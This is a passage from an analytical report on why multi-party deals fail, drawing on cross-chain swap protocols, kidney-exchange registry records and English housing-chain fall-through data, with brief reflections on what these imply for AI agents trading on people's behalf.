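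Both the order and the deadlines matter. If the seller locked the title before the trader had locked the bitcoins, the buyer could take the car and leave the seller unpaid. If the trader's and the buyer's contracts expired at the same moment, the seller could claim the bitcoins at the last second and leave the trader no time to collect from the buyer.

The protocol does not protect people from their own agents' mistakes. If the buyer's agent gave away the secret on day 2, the trader could take the buyer's currency before the seller had locked the title. If somebody talked a language-model agent into disclosing the secret, its principal could therefore lose the full price of the car.

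### Which sets of transfers can work

Herlihy extends the idea to any number of parties and sets three conditions for a protocol. If every party follows the rules, every transfer must happen. If some parties break the rules, no party that follows them may give something up without receiving everything it was due. No group may gain by breaking the rules together. He proves that a protocol meeting the first two conditions also meets the third exactly when every party can be reached from every other by following the transfers from giver to receiver.

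Reachability is necessary because, if some parties cannot be reached from others, everyone can be divided into two groups, X and Y, with assets going from X to Y but nothing coming back. The members of X can then carry out the transfers among themselves and keep everything they owe to Y without losing anything.

Now suppose everyone can be reached, and a group of cheats withholds one payment. The person who was due that payment is following the rules and so releases nothing. The next person then misses something too, and so on. Since some path leads back to the cheats, they eventually miss something they were due.

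The cheats would still gain if they received something and gave nothing, but this cannot happen. Whoever gave it to them followed the rules and so must have received everything due. The same is true of whoever supplied that party, and so on back along the path. The path leads back to the cheats, so they must have given something too.

A kidney cycle meets the condition, but a chain that begins with a donor who receives nothing does not, because no transfer leads back to that donor. The first pair can accept a kidney for its patient and then refuse to give one without losing anything, and no arrangement of secrets and deadlines can change that. The chain can still work if people keep their word. Herlihy's model also treats giving without receiving as a loss, but the first donor doesn't see it that way.

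In a housing chain, homes pass in only one direction, so the chain meets the test only if payments also count as transfers. Every party can then be reached from every other.

Two complications remain. First, every loop of transfers needs at least one person with a secret, as *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (Imoto, Sudo and colleagues, 2019) explains. Ann and Bill form a loop, since one gives money and the other a flat. So do Bill and Carol, and so do Carol and Dan. Nobody belongs to all three loops, so the chain needs at least two secrets and a more elaborate system of deadlines. Second, Bill would have to lock the full price of Carol's house before he received Ann's money.

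Rearranging the payments solves both problems. Suppose Bill's flat costs £200,000, Carol's house £300,000 and Dan's £400,000. Ann could pay her £200,000 directly to Dan, and Bill and Carol could each pay him £100,000. Each would then lock only money they already had. Every loop would pass through Dan, so a single secret, chosen by him, would be enough. If Ann needed a mortgage, her bank would have to join the swap, supplying money and receiving a legal claim on the flat.

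None of this would stop Bill from leaving for a cheaper house. Herlihy assumes that everyone who agreed to a swap still prefers it to no swap, and a better offer from outside breaks that assumption. If Bill's agent finds one before locking his money, it can back out by doing nothing. The protocol then works as designed and everyone's property is safe, but coordination has still failed, and Carol and Dan lose the £27,000 that the move was worth to them.

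Even without outside offers, whether the theorem holds depends on what people want. *Cross-chain Swaps with Preferences* (Chan, Chrobak and Lesani, 2022) considers people who would rather carry out only part of a deal. In one example, two people are supposed to trade with each other and with two others, but both would prefer to trade only with each other. Everyone can be reached from everyone else through the trades, yet the two can do better by deserting the other two, and no protocol can prevent this.

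Chan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a safe protocol exists is computationally infeasible in general, although a computer can check every possibility when there are few parties. Such a check would probably be feasible for four households, but might not be for a large network of supply contracts.

### Passing on what you do not yet own

Rearranging payments is not always possible, because some people make their living by reselling. Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) give the example of a ticket broker in *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*. A theatre owner will sell two tickets for 100 coins, and a customer will pay 101. The broker wants to buy the tickets with the customer's money and keep one coin, but has nothing to lock because he starts with neither the tickets nor the money.

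They propose a "cross-chain deal", which adds provisional transfers. The theatre owner and the customer put the tickets and coins into escrow, where a smart contract holds them until the deal is settled. The contract records who will own each asset if the deal succeeds and who will own it if the deal fails. The customer provisionally passes 101 coins to the broker, who provisionally passes 100 of them to the theatre owner. The tickets go the other way. Everyone then checks what they stand to receive and votes on whether to go ahead. Bill could use Ann's money in the same way.

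Herlihy and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce all-or-nothing execution when parties may behave in any way. In one of their examples, a broker arranges a currency exchange between two customers and, to save time, uses her own stock of both currencies. A virus then infects her system, which stops communicating with the first customer but deals normally with the second. The first customer gets his money back when the deadline passes, and the second completes her exchange. Only half the deal has gone through, but neither customer has lost anything, and the broker bears the cost.

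Their more modest aim is therefore that anyone who follows the rules ends up no worse off, however badly the others behave. Each party decides in advance which partial outcomes would be acceptable to it. Nobody's assets may stay locked forever, and if everyone follows the rules and is satisfied, every transfer must happen. No protocol can guarantee this last requirement while messages may take any length of time to arrive.

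"No worse off" refers only to the assets in the deal. If Carol's sale fell through, she would count as no worse off because she still had her house, even though she had paid a surveyor and turned other buyers away.

### Two ways of voting

Herlihy and colleagues describe two protocols for the final vote. In the timelock protocol, parties vote on the blockchains that hold the assets they are due to receive. The theatre owner wants to vote on the coin blockchain, but has no reason to vote promptly on the ticket blockchain. Since his vote is public, the customer can copy it there. Each asset goes to its new owner once its contract has every party's vote, and returns to its old owner if any vote is missing by the deadline.

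The protocol allows more time for copied votes, so a direct vote must arrive within one step, a vote copied once within two, and so on. A single fixed deadline for each blockchain would not work, because each deadline would have to be later than the other. If the broker voted on the coin blockchain at the last moment, the customer would need extra time to copy that vote to the ticket blockchain. If the broker did so on the ticket blockchain, the theatre owner would need extra time to copy the vote to the coin blockchain.

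The other protocol records all the votes on a shared blockchain. The deal succeeds if everyone votes to go ahead before anyone votes to cancel. Each party then takes proof of the result to the contracts that hold the assets.

| | Timelock protocol | Shared blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Message delays | Must have a known limit | Need no known limit |
| Outcome for those who follow the rules | Can be success for one and cancellation for another | Same for all |
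| Time needed for the vote | Grows with the number of parties | Does not grow with the number of parties |
| Effect of a long attack on the network | Someone may lose an asset they were due | Assets stay locked until the attack ends |
| Whom the parties must trust | The blockchains that hold the assets | Those blockchains and the operators of the shared one |

The worst case is more serious under the timelock protocol. If attackers kept the broker and the customer offline long enough, the theatre owner could end up with both the coins and the tickets. Technically, the victims would have broken the rules by failing to claim in time. Longer deadlines make such an attack more expensive but lock up everyone's assets for longer.

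A shared blockchain avoids that loss, but its operators could make certain deals fail by ignoring them. Its record must also be final. On a blockchain like Bitcoin's, a cheat could secretly prepare a rival version of the record that contained a vote to cancel. The cheat could then use the false version to recover their own asset and the true one to collect everyone else's.

The timelock protocol would need fewer signature checks than a shared blockchain for the four households, but could need more for a group of ten. A timelock contract may have to check up to 16 signatures per asset with four parties and up to 100 with ten. A shared blockchain with 100 operators, of whom up to 33 might be dishonest, needs 34 signatures per asset however many parties there are.

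Herlihy and colleagues also sketch a proof that any protocol that tolerates unlimited delays needs one record that everyone consults. A single step must settle whether the deal succeeds or fails. If one party could settle it as a success on one blockchain while another settled it as a failure on a second, nobody could tell which had come first. Agents that represent different firms must therefore agree on a common platform before they can agree on a deal.

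### What the waiting costs

Protection against loss requires people to lock up their assets while others decide. In Herlihy's swap, a single loop of n parties can take up to 2n steps, and the first person to lock an asset may have to wait that long to get it back. With ten parties and one day per step, that is 20 days. A troublemaker could repeatedly propose attractive swaps and abandon them, and the others would lose only the use of their assets during each attempt. For Carol that could be a serious loss, because she could not sell her house to anyone else in the meantime.

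Waiting also gives whoever moves last a free option. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a seller who signs a statement that the buyer will own a property and owe the price as soon as the buyer signs too. Neither can cheat the other, but the buyer can wait months before deciding, while the seller can neither sell to anyone else nor be sure of a sale.

A deadline limits this advantage but does not remove it. In the car swap, the buyer alone decides on day 4 whether to reveal the secret. Suppose the agreed price is worth £10,000, and similar cars are equally likely to cost £9,000 or £11,000 by then. If the price has risen, the buyer completes the swap. If it has fallen, the buyer lets the deadline pass, takes the money back and buys another car. Compared with a binding contract, the buyer saves £1,000 half the time, so the option is worth £500 on average. The seller bears the cost, because the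 sale goes through only when cars have become more expensive.

Calling in a third party only when needed does not solve this problem either. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely contract-signing protocol of this kind, a party who holds back from using the third party gives the other an advantage. Agents would probably exploit this advantage more often than people do, because they can watch prices constantly and act in the last second before a deadline.

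The usual proposal is a deposit. Herlihy suggests that the parties could post bonds and, after a failed swap, check the blockchains to see who had not taken an available step, but he leaves open whether this would work. Herlihy and colleagues suggest a small deposit that a party loses if it is the first to make the deal fail. In the car example, the deposit would have to be above £1,000, because with a deposit of £500 the buyer would still gain £500 by leaving when the price fell. Deposits also increase the amount of money people have to lock up, and a blockchain can show that Bill's agent failed to act but not why.

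### Promises that no ledger can hold

All these guarantees cover only what a blockchain can record and transfer. Herlihy says so, and notes that his theorem would fail if the seller delivered the car by drone without recording the transfer. In his example, the contract holds the car's title, not the car itself. The title is useful only if the state recognises the blockchain record, and the car's engine may still not work.

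Kidney exchange is the clearest case of a trade in which no contract can hold what is being exchanged. A program cannot keep a kidney until everyone has voted, and a third party cannot take one back after a transplant. The exchange cycle passes Herlihy's test in theory, but the hospitals have to rely on the timing of the operations for protection.

Other services have a similar problem. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a provider usually cannot take back a digital service once the customer has received it. A third party can sometimes control the right to a service instead. For example, it can cancel an airline ticket before the flight, but after the flight it can only prove that the passenger owes the fare. If the third party can neither produce the missing service nor cancel what the other side has received, the only remedy left is compensation, such as a payment. Pagnia and colleagues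 rank compensation below delivery of the original item because it isn't what the parties set out to exchange.

Quality is hard to guarantee because somebody has to check it. A computer can confirm that a payment is genuine or that a file matches a published fingerprint, but it cannot confirm a promise of "high performance", which Pagnia and colleagues consider too vague for a formal test. Simple tests are also easy to cheat. If a buyer's software accepts any report that contains certain keywords, the seller can paste those words into a worthless text.

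Much of a house move has the same problem. A contract could hold the money and perhaps the legal titles, but not Carol's promise to leave by noon or her assurance that the roof doesn't leak. It could wait for a surveyor to confirm that the roof is sound, but then Bill and Carol would both have to trust the surveyor. The maintenance contracts that Vodafone lets software negotiate consist mostly of such promises. Escrow can secure the payment, but someone has to judge whether the engineer did the work properly.

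## Records from kidney exchange

Kidney exchanges operate without most of the devices described so far. Nobody can hold a kidney in escrow, and a donor can withdraw without penalty at any time before the anaesthetic. Exchanges have nevertheless completed thousands of linked transplants, and some have recorded how many planned transplants failed, at what stage and why.

### Swaps, chains and bridge donors

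Suppose Maya needs a kidney and her brother Noah would give her one of his, but her immune system would reject it. Priya needs a kidney too, and she can't take one from her husband Omar for the same reason. If Noah's kidney suits Priya and Omar's suits Maya, the two donors can trade, which doctors call paired donation. About a third of American patients with a willing living donor are incompatible with that donor, according to *Broken Chains and Reneging* (Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues, 2017). Their main alternative to a trade is to wait for a kidney from someone who has died. Dickerson and colleagues report that 36,158 Americans joined that waiting list in 2014, while 16,893 left it after receiving a kidney.

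Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a cycle at the same time so that no donor can back out after the patient they are paired with has received a kidney. Each transplant takes two operations, one on the donor and one on the patient, so a cycle of three pairs requires six operations at once. Most exchanges allow no more than three pairs in a cycle.

A chain is easier to organise because its transplants need not happen at the same time. The donor who starts it, called a non-directed donor, gives to Maya, Noah gives to Priya, and Omar gives to the next patient. The last donor usually gives to somebody on the waiting list. If no suitable patient is available when Noah's turn comes, he waits. Cowan and colleagues call him a bridge donor if he gives more than a day after Maya receives her kidney. Some bridge donors have waited a year or two.

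Rees, Kopke and colleagues (2009), in *A Nonsimultaneous, Extended, Altruistic-Donor Chain*, described the first chain of this kind, which began with a single donor in July 2007 and included ten transplants. The economist Roth (2026) recalls in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary* that this donor was Matt Jones and the first bridge donor was Ron Bunnell.

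The main safeguard in such a chain is that each pair receives a kidney before giving one. This does nothing to keep Noah from backing out after Maya's transplant, but it limits the harm if he does. Priya would lose the kidney she was expecting, which could be serious if her health is failing, but Omar would still have both of his, and the couple could join another swap.

Surgeons have sometimes departed from this order. *Asynchronous, Out-of-Sequence, Transcontinental Chain Kidney Transplantation* (Butt, Gritsch and colleagues, 2009) reports a chain with transplants out of sequence. Cowan and colleagues warn that a break in such a chain can harm its members more severely.

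### Why most matches never reach surgery

Exchange software proposes matches from medical records, and hospitals then decide whether to accept them. One important check is the crossmatch, a laboratory test of whether the patient's antibodies would attack the donor's cells.

In October 2010 the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which administers the American transplant system, started a national exchange. Leishman, Formica and colleagues (2013) covered its first two years in *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)*. Hospitals declined 444 of 478 offers, or 93%, and 27 of the 610 patients who had joined had received a transplant.

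Of the declined offers, 53% failed only because another match in the same cycle or chain had failed. That is about 235 knock-on failures and 209 direct ones, so each direct failure caused slightly more than one other on average. Some of the knock-on matches would probably have failed anyway, since hospitals had not finished checking them.

Antibodies accounted for 36% of the direct refusals. In 10%, the patient or donor was involved in another exchange, and in a further 10%, the patient or donor was too ill or unavailable. Other reasons included the size and function of the kidney. Dickerson and colleagues also mention failures caused by pregnancies, by patients receiving a kidney from the waiting list, and by non-directed donors running out of patience. Few of these failures resemble Bill's decision to leave for a cheaper house. The closest are those in which a pair found a transplant through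 another exchange.

Successful matches took a median of 91 days from offer to transplant. A failed match can therefore harm a sick patient even if nobody has had surgery, because it takes up weeks in which the patient might have found another donor.

UNOS responded by running its software weekly instead of monthly and by letting hospitals rule out unsuitable donors in advance. It also cut the longest chain segment the software could propose from 20 transplants to four. A rough calculation suggests that this change lost almost no transplants and spared the other 16 pairs a wait that would almost never have led to one. Dickerson and colleagues estimate from the early UNOS data that a planned transplant had about a 30% chance of passing the crossmatch. At that rate, a chain of 20 that stops at its first failure produces 0.429 transplants on average, and a chain of four produces 0.425.

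Success rates have since risen only a little. Gauntt and Toll (2022), in *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, found that about 10% of matches had succeeded since 2016. The rate rose after UNOS began reminding hospitals to screen donors in advance and changed its rules on tissue matching. The exchange arranged 366 transplants in its first ten years. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* proposes shorter deadlines for evaluating offers, deadlines for surgery, and changes to keep administrative problems from stopping an exchange.

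British results look very different, with 72% of identified transplants going ahead, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*. *Building Kidney Exchange Programmes in Europe* reports that some large American hospitals arrange most of their swaps themselves and send only their hardest cases to a national exchange, which may explain part of the difference. The United States also has three national exchanges, which don't wait for a large pool of patients to build up, whereas European exchanges commonly do. The two countries may also count matches at different stages, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from better organisation.

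### Choosing matches that are likely to survive

UNOS's software chose the set of matches that would be worth most if every transplant went ahead. Dickerson and colleagues wanted it to choose the set with the highest expected value instead, using the formulas given earlier for cycles and chains.

The two methods can lead to different choices even when every transplant is equally risky. If each transplant has a 30% chance of success, a two-way swap goes through 9% of the time and a three-way swap 2.7% of the time. The two-way swap therefore produces 0.18 transplants on average and the three-way swap 0.08. Three-way swaps produce more transplants on average only when fewer than a third of planned transplants fail.

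Dickerson and colleagues compared the two methods using the actual patients and donors from 161 UNOS match runs between October 2010 and November 2014, with assumed failure rates.

| Assumed failure rate | Expected transplants per run, UNOS's method | Expected transplants per run, allowing for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every transplant | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Up to 20% for a quarter of transplants, at least 80% for the rest | 0.51 | 1.89 |

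Both rows have the same average failure rate, but the gain is about nine times as large in the second because the software can pick out the reliable transplants, which it can do only if it has data identifying them. The patients were real but the failures were simulated, so 1.89 is an estimate of the benefit of good information, not a count of operations.

A rough estimate of the failure rate is enough to get the smaller gain. When the true rate was 70%, entering any figure from 40% to 90% into the software gave an extra 0.14 transplants per run. Figures from 10% to 30% gave an extra 0.01, because the software kept choosing three-way swaps.

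Choosing reliable matches can be unfair to sensitised patients, who are hard to match because they have antibodies against many donors. In some exchanges, their planned transplants fail more often. When Dickerson and colleagues used failure rates from one of those exchanges, their method increased the total number of transplants but reduced the number for highly sensitised patients. Giving those patients about three times the normal weight eliminated that reduction and still increased the total by roughly 10%. At about five times the normal weight, the total was no higher than under UNOS's method, but these patients received about 25% more transplants. An agent that learned to avoid unreliable partners could similarly shut out people in a weak position.

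### What happens once a chain has begun

The best evidence on later failures comes from the National Kidney Registry, which helped arrange almost two-thirds of American paired transplants in 2015. Cowan and colleagues reviewed all 1,748 of its transplants from 2008 to May 2016, which took place in 344 chains and 78 cycles. Twenty chains (5.8%) and one cycle broke.

| Reason for the break | Number |
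|---|---|
| A bridge donor developed a medical problem | 8 |
| A donor chose not to proceed | 6 |
| The recipient's surgeon declined the kidney | 4 |
| Other, including medical problems in recipients | 3 |

UNOS's 93% is a share of all offers, most of which failed while hospitals were still checking whether the transplants were possible, whereas the registry's 5.8% is a share of chains that had passed those checks. The registry also lost most of its offers at the early stage. In 2016, about 3,500 offers led to 399 transplants, an 11% success rate that is close to UNOS's. Anyone measuring how often AI agents' deals fail would also have to separate early failures from late ones, because agents that abandoned nine out of ten tentative deals might do little harm if they did so before anyone had given anything up.

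The six donors who chose not to proceed were 1.5% of the registry's 407 bridge donors. Researchers had expected many more withdrawals. A 2009 simulation by Gentry and colleagues assumed that 5% of bridge donors would withdraw each month, and withdrawals broke 17 of its 48 chains (35%) over 24 simulated months. The comparable figure for the registry is six of 344 chains (1.7%).

This comparison makes the simulation look worse than it was. Only 36% of the registry's chains used bridge donors, and withdrawals broke about 5% of those. Bridge donors' waits were also short, with a median of 13 days by 2015. At the assumed rate of 5% a month, only about 2% of donors would withdraw in that time. The assumption was still too pessimistic for the registry's later years, but much of the difference comes from how the registry organised its chains.

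Withdrawals also became much rarer over the period covered by the 1.5% average. Five of the six happened in 2008 and 2009, when the registry used 38 bridge donors, so about 13% of those donors withdrew. Only one of the next 369 did. The median wait was 59 days in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One early donor left after a long wait in which many crossmatches failed and the donor's career and personal life changed. The registry later shortened the waits, used fewer bridge donors per chain, and froze donors' blood so that laboratories could run new tests without calling them back. Cowan and colleagues point out that withdrawals fell over the same period, but there were too few to show which change mattered most, or whether the first two years were simply unlucky.

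Cowan and colleagues also conclude that breaks have no significant effect on chain length, since broken chains averaged 4.8 transplants and the others 4.6. This is weak evidence. A long chain has more opportunities to break, so the chains that broke might otherwise have run well beyond the average. The comparison also includes only 20 broken chains, so it could easily miss a substantial loss.

The study was not independent of the registry. Joe Sinacore, who co-wrote it, was the registry's director of education and development, and another co-author, Jeffrey Veale, sat on its medical board. The registry charges hospitals fees for its services and gains from a reputation for reliability. Hospitals also reported the causes of breaks voluntarily, and a donor with second thoughts could have given a medical excuse. But even if all eight bridge donors with medical problems had really changed their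 minds, the withdrawal rate would be 14 out of 407, or 3.4%.

### How the registry repairs a break

Eight of the 21 breaks happened on the day of surgery, when they are hardest to repair. Surgeons often do several of a chain's transplants together, so the rule of receiving before giving offers little protection that day. A donor may already have given a kidney when the one meant for their own patient falls through.

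The registry first tries to cancel or postpone the remaining operations. If it is too late, it looks for a bridge donor or non-directed donor who can provide a kidney for the patient left without one. The hospitals at both ends must also name a backup patient from their own waiting lists, so that no kidney goes to waste. In all four cases where the recipient's surgeon declined a kidney, the donor's hospital found a use for it. In one case, the hospital gave the kidney that same day to a patient from another incompatible pair. That patient's donor continued the chain, and seven more transplants followed.

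If a surgeon declines a kidney that has already been shipped and it goes back to the donor's hospital, the surgeon's hospital, not the donor, pays the shipping and logistics costs. This is a small charge for withdrawing.

Patients who have lost their donor without receiving a kidney get priority in later chains. The registry arranges for a new chain to end with such a patient, even if a different chain would produce more transplants. Only past non-directed donors who now need a kidney rank higher. Every patient in the broken chains eventually received a transplant, typically within six months of rejoining the registry's list. The priority works like insurance for these patients, but it makes some others wait longer.

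The registry also tried to find medical problems earlier. One bridge donor turned out to have a suspicious cyst, and others had declining kidney function. Hospitals now have to share donors' CT scans with the recipient's surgeons in advance, and donors with borderline kidney function need an extra scan.

A newer arrangement reverses the order of the original chains. A donor gives first, and the patient they want to help receives a voucher for priority when a suitable kidney becomes available. The National Kidney Registry (2022) tracks a shift from paired donation to vouchers and counts the swaps that voucher donors have rescued. Vouchers remove the risk that a bridge donor will back out, because the donor has already given. The patient depends instead on the registry's ability to keep its promise, possibly years later.

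### Different countries, different rules

National programmes differ in how much of this risk they accept. Kute, Patel and colleagues compared five of them in 2021, in *Non-simultaneous kidney exchange cycles in resource-restricted countries without non-directed donation*.

| Country | Chains spread over time | Cycles spread over time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | No |
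| United Kingdom | Very short ones only | No |
| Netherlands | No | No |
| Australia | No | No |

Kute and colleagues spread the transplants in each exchange cycle over time at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. They had no non-directed donors to start chains, and hospitals in poorer countries often lack the operating rooms and staff to do every transplant in a cycle at once. Between 2015 and 2020 they completed 17 such cycles, with 67 transplants and 23 bridge donors. No donor withdrew, and in 22 cases a donor gave a kidney before their own patient had received one.

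To guard against donors withdrawing, the hospital had psychiatrists assess them and had the pairs meet before surgery, in the hope that a donor would find it harder to abandon someone they knew. Bridge donors waited a median of two days. The hospital generally did not ask patients who would be hard to match again to depend on a bridge donor. If a bridge donor had withdrawn, the hospital planned to ask the state government for special permission to give the stranded patient a kidney from a deceased donor.

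Twenty-three donors are too few to show that withdrawals are rare. Even if each had a 12% chance of withdrawing, the chance of seeing no withdrawals would be about 5%. The experiment shows that careful staff can run these cycles on a small scale, but a country that copied the timing without the precautions could get a different result.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

We can probably infer little about AI agents from the low withdrawal rate. Bridge donors have passed medical and psychiatric checks and agreed to surgery to help someone they care about. Many would feel ashamed to accept a stranger's kidney for a relative and then refuse to give their own. Bill's agent may have no such reluctance to back out unless its developer has trained it to keep agreements, and Bill may never learn whom it has let down.

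Bridge donors also have less to gain by leaving than parties to a commercial chain do. Nearly every country bans the sale of organs, so no rival buyer can legally offer Noah £5,000 for his kidney. He would avoid an operation by leaving, but his sister already has her transplant, so he has no reason to look for a better deal. A party to a commercial chain can get a better offer on any day before completion. People in kidney exchanges do use outside options when they have them, as the UNOS pairs involved in other exchanges show.

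Shorter waits might help agents too, since they leave less time for circumstances to change. Software could cut many delays from weeks to minutes. But an agent can compare hundreds of alternatives in those minutes, so shorter waits may not reduce the number of better offers it finds.

Repairing a broken chain depends on having someone in charge. No single American exchange includes every patient, but the National Kidney Registry controls its own chains and can direct the next one to a patient who has been left without a kidney. If Bill drops Carol, nobody can order another buyer to buy her house. A platform that hosted all the agents could give her priority with new buyers. Agents working for separate firms would first have to agree on who had that power and who would bear the cost.

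Requiring each party to receive before it gives relies less on good character, but someone has to take the place of the non-directed donor. In a commercial chain, a lender could supply the first asset and collect payment from the last party. If the assets were of equal value and one party received an asset but passed nothing on, the lender would lose the value of one asset, however long the chain was. The parties further along would still have what they started with.

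## Records from housing chains in England

English house sales are a closer parallel to commercial deals between AI agents than kidney exchanges are, because a home buyer who backs out for a cheaper house can save thousands of pounds, while a bridge donor who backs out gains little. Each household also has its own advisers, and nobody is in charge of the whole chain. About a quarter of agreed sales collapse. The evidence on why they collapse is much weaker than the kidney registries' records, because most of it comes from surveys and from companies that sell to worried home movers.

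### From offer to completion

An accepted offer on a house in England is not legally binding. For the next few months the home is "sold subject to contract" while the buyer applies for a mortgage, pays for a survey and has a solicitor check the legal title. Both sides sign copies of the contract, which takes effect only when their solicitors exchange them. Until then, either side can withdraw without owing the other anything. On completion day, often a week or two after exchange, the buyer pays the rest of the price and gets the keys.

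Suppose Ann is buying Bill's house, Bill is buying Carol's, and Carol is buying Dan's. Each household wants its sale and its purchase to become binding together. Otherwise Bill, for example, might have to buy Carol's house after losing his own buyer. Solicitors come close to this with a standard sequence of phone calls. Ann's solicitor promises Bill's to exchange contracts if asked by 5 pm. Bill's solicitor makes the same promise to Carol's, but with a deadline of 4 pm. Carol's solicitor can then exchange with Dan's and call Bill's before 4 pm to secure Carol's sale. Bill's solicitor still has an hour to call Ann's.

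The staggered deadlines work like those in Herlihy's three-way swap, but professional discipline takes the place of a smart contract. A solicitor who breaks such a promise can lose the right to practise and may have to pay for the damage. The exchange is not quite atomic, because if Carol's solicitor exchanged contracts with Dan's and then missed the four o'clock deadline, Carol would have to buy Dan's house without a buyer for her own.

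At exchange, each buyer pays a deposit, usually 10% of the price, and sellers can normally put the deposit they receive towards the one they owe. Suppose Ann is buying Bill's home for £200,000, Bill is buying Carol's for £300,000 and Carol is buying Dan's for £400,000. Ann pays £20,000, Bill adds £10,000 and Carol adds another £10,000, so Dan's solicitor ends up holding £40,000. If Ann then fails to complete, Bill may keep her deposit, but he has already passed it on, and without the rest of her money he cannot pay Carol, who may keep his. Carol cannot pay Dan for the same reason. Dan has £40,000 and an unsold house, Ann has lost £20,000, and Bill and Carol have lost £10,000 each. Bill and Carol can each sue the buyer below them for the loss, but can recover it only if that buyer has money.

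Few people default after exchange because they have so much to lose, so most of the risk comes in the months before it. The government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) puts the average time from accepted offer to completion at around 120 days, about 60% longer than in 2007. Because no household commits until all are ready, the whole chain waits for the slowest one, and the others can withdraw in the meantime.

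The property data company TwentyCi found that 38% of failures happen in the first four weeks after a sale is agreed, according to Today's Conveyancer's *‘Modest but meaningful’ drop in fall-through rates across UK* (2026). That is just over 2% of agreed sales a week, compared with less than 1% a week after week 12.

In a survey in Santander's *Fixing the broken chain* (2025), by contrast, only 17% of failures happened in the first month and 43% happened after three months or more. The bank concludes that failure becomes more likely as a sale goes on, but the 43% covers every month from the third onwards. People may also remember late failures better, since by then they have usually paid for surveys and legal work.

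### How many sales collapse

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The government puts the rate at around one in three, while TwentyCi puts it at 23.7% for the first quarter of 2026. In the government announcement *Homebuying shake-up to slash delays, cut costs and stop sales falling through* (2026), Johan Svanstrom, who runs the property website Rightmove, says that over one in five sales "initially" fall through. The highest failure figure comes from a trade-press report, *UK property sales fall 7.3% year-on-year amid rising fall-throughs* (Loc, 2026), in which only 55% of homes leaving estate agents' books in August 2026 had completed.

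| Rate | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Loc | Homes that left estate agents' books without completing, including those that never found a buyer |
| About 1 in 3 | Government | Sales that fall through, with no stated method |
| 23.7% | TwentyCi | Concluded listings with an agreed sale that failed to complete |
| Over 1 in 5 | Rightmove | Sales that "initially" fall through, which seems to include homes that later find another buyer |

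A household can lose a buyer and still move. Suppose ten households find buyers. Seven sell to their first buyer, two lose their first buyer and sell to a second, and one loses two buyers before selling to a third. Four of the 14 agreements have failed and three of the ten households have lost a buyer, but all ten have moved.

Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between a third and a quarter. The consultancy WPI Economics estimated for Santander that 530,000 sales fail each year in England and Wales. Added to the 970,000 sales completed in 2024, that gives a failure rate of 35%, close to the government's figure.

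TwentyCi counted far fewer fall-throughs, with 67,489 in the whole United Kingdom in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure was 71,959, according to Loc (2026), in *Property fall-throughs rise 6.6% in second quarter of 2026*. The percentage changes in The Intermediary's *Property fall-throughs rise 9.8% in Q1, House Buyer Bureau finds* (2026) and London Loves Property's *Fall-throughs hit housing market for £1bn annually* (2026) imply about 61,500 in the last quarter of 2025 and 82,000 in the quarter before. That makes about 283,000 for the year to June 2026, little more than half of Santander's number, even though TwentyCi's count covers a larger area. Using 283,000 instead of 530,000 lowers Santander's failure rate from 35% to 23%.

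TwentyCi's rate is the better guide to agreed sales, because the company explains what it counts and Santander does not show how WPI reached its total. Some of the failures Santander reports may be attempted purchases that no estate agent recorded as agreed.

Estimates of the cost differ too. Santander puts buyers' and sellers' direct losses at £560 million a year, with an average of £1,240. That average seems to cover only the 85% of people who lost money, since £1,240 for each of 530,000 failures would be £657 million. Lost work, lost leisure and distress bring Santander's total to £1.5 billion. House Buyer Bureau, a company that buys homes directly from owners, estimates a loss of £3,544 per seller. These direct losses are mostly wasted fees and exclude the value of the move itself, such as Carol's £15,000, though a household that moves a few months later may lose only part of that value.

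### Which failures spread

Santander's poll comes closest to separating sales that fail because of a problem of their own, such as a bad property survey, from sales that fail because another sale did. The polling company JL Partners questioned 2,363 people in July 2025, deliberately including extra people whose transactions had failed. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Common reasons for failure | Share |
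|---|---|
| The seller accepted a higher offer | 25.5% |
| The process took too long | 19.3% |
| A survey showed problems | 16.3% |
| The seller withdrew without explanation | 15.7% |
| The seller had nowhere else to move | 14.2% |
| There were problems in the wider chain | 13.5% |
| The respondent's own buyer pulled out | 11.8% |
| The respondent could not get a mortgage | 10.5% |

Three of these reasons involve the chain and add up to 39.5%, but some people probably gave more than one of them, so between 14% and 40% of people blamed the chain. Failures travelled in both directions. Some buyers lost the money they needed when their own buyer left, and others lost a home because the seller had nowhere to go. Some of those sellers may never have found a home to buy, in which case the problem didn't begin with a failed sale.

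Quick Move Now's *More Than 1 in 4 Uk Property Sales Collapse* (2026) reports a lower figure, with broken chains causing 12.5% of failed sales in early 2026. The other causes account for 37.5%, 31.25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. All five percentages are multiples of 6.25%, as they would be if the sample were 16 failed sales, two of them caused by broken chains. The sample could also have been 32 or 48. If it was 16, the true share caused by broken chains could plausibly be from 2% to 38%.

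Quick Move Now buys and resells homes, and its figures appear to come from its own deals. The company never needs to sell one home to pay for another, or to move out of the one it is selling. It is therefore always at the end of a chain, where a failure can reach it from only one side.

Quick Move Now's *26% of property sales fell through before completion in 2025* attributes 13% of failed sales to broken chains. The listed causes add up to 113%. Removing one of two very similar entries about failed price negotiations would bring the total to exactly 100%, so the company may have counted the same sales twice.

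None of these sources gives failure rates by length of chain, which would be the best test of how far failures spread. For a rough estimate, suppose every sale belonged to a chain of three, any failure stopped all three sales, and 24% of sales failed overall. Each sale would then have a 9% chance of failing for a reason of its own, and about 64% of failures would happen only because another sale in the chain failed. With chains of two, that share would be 47%.

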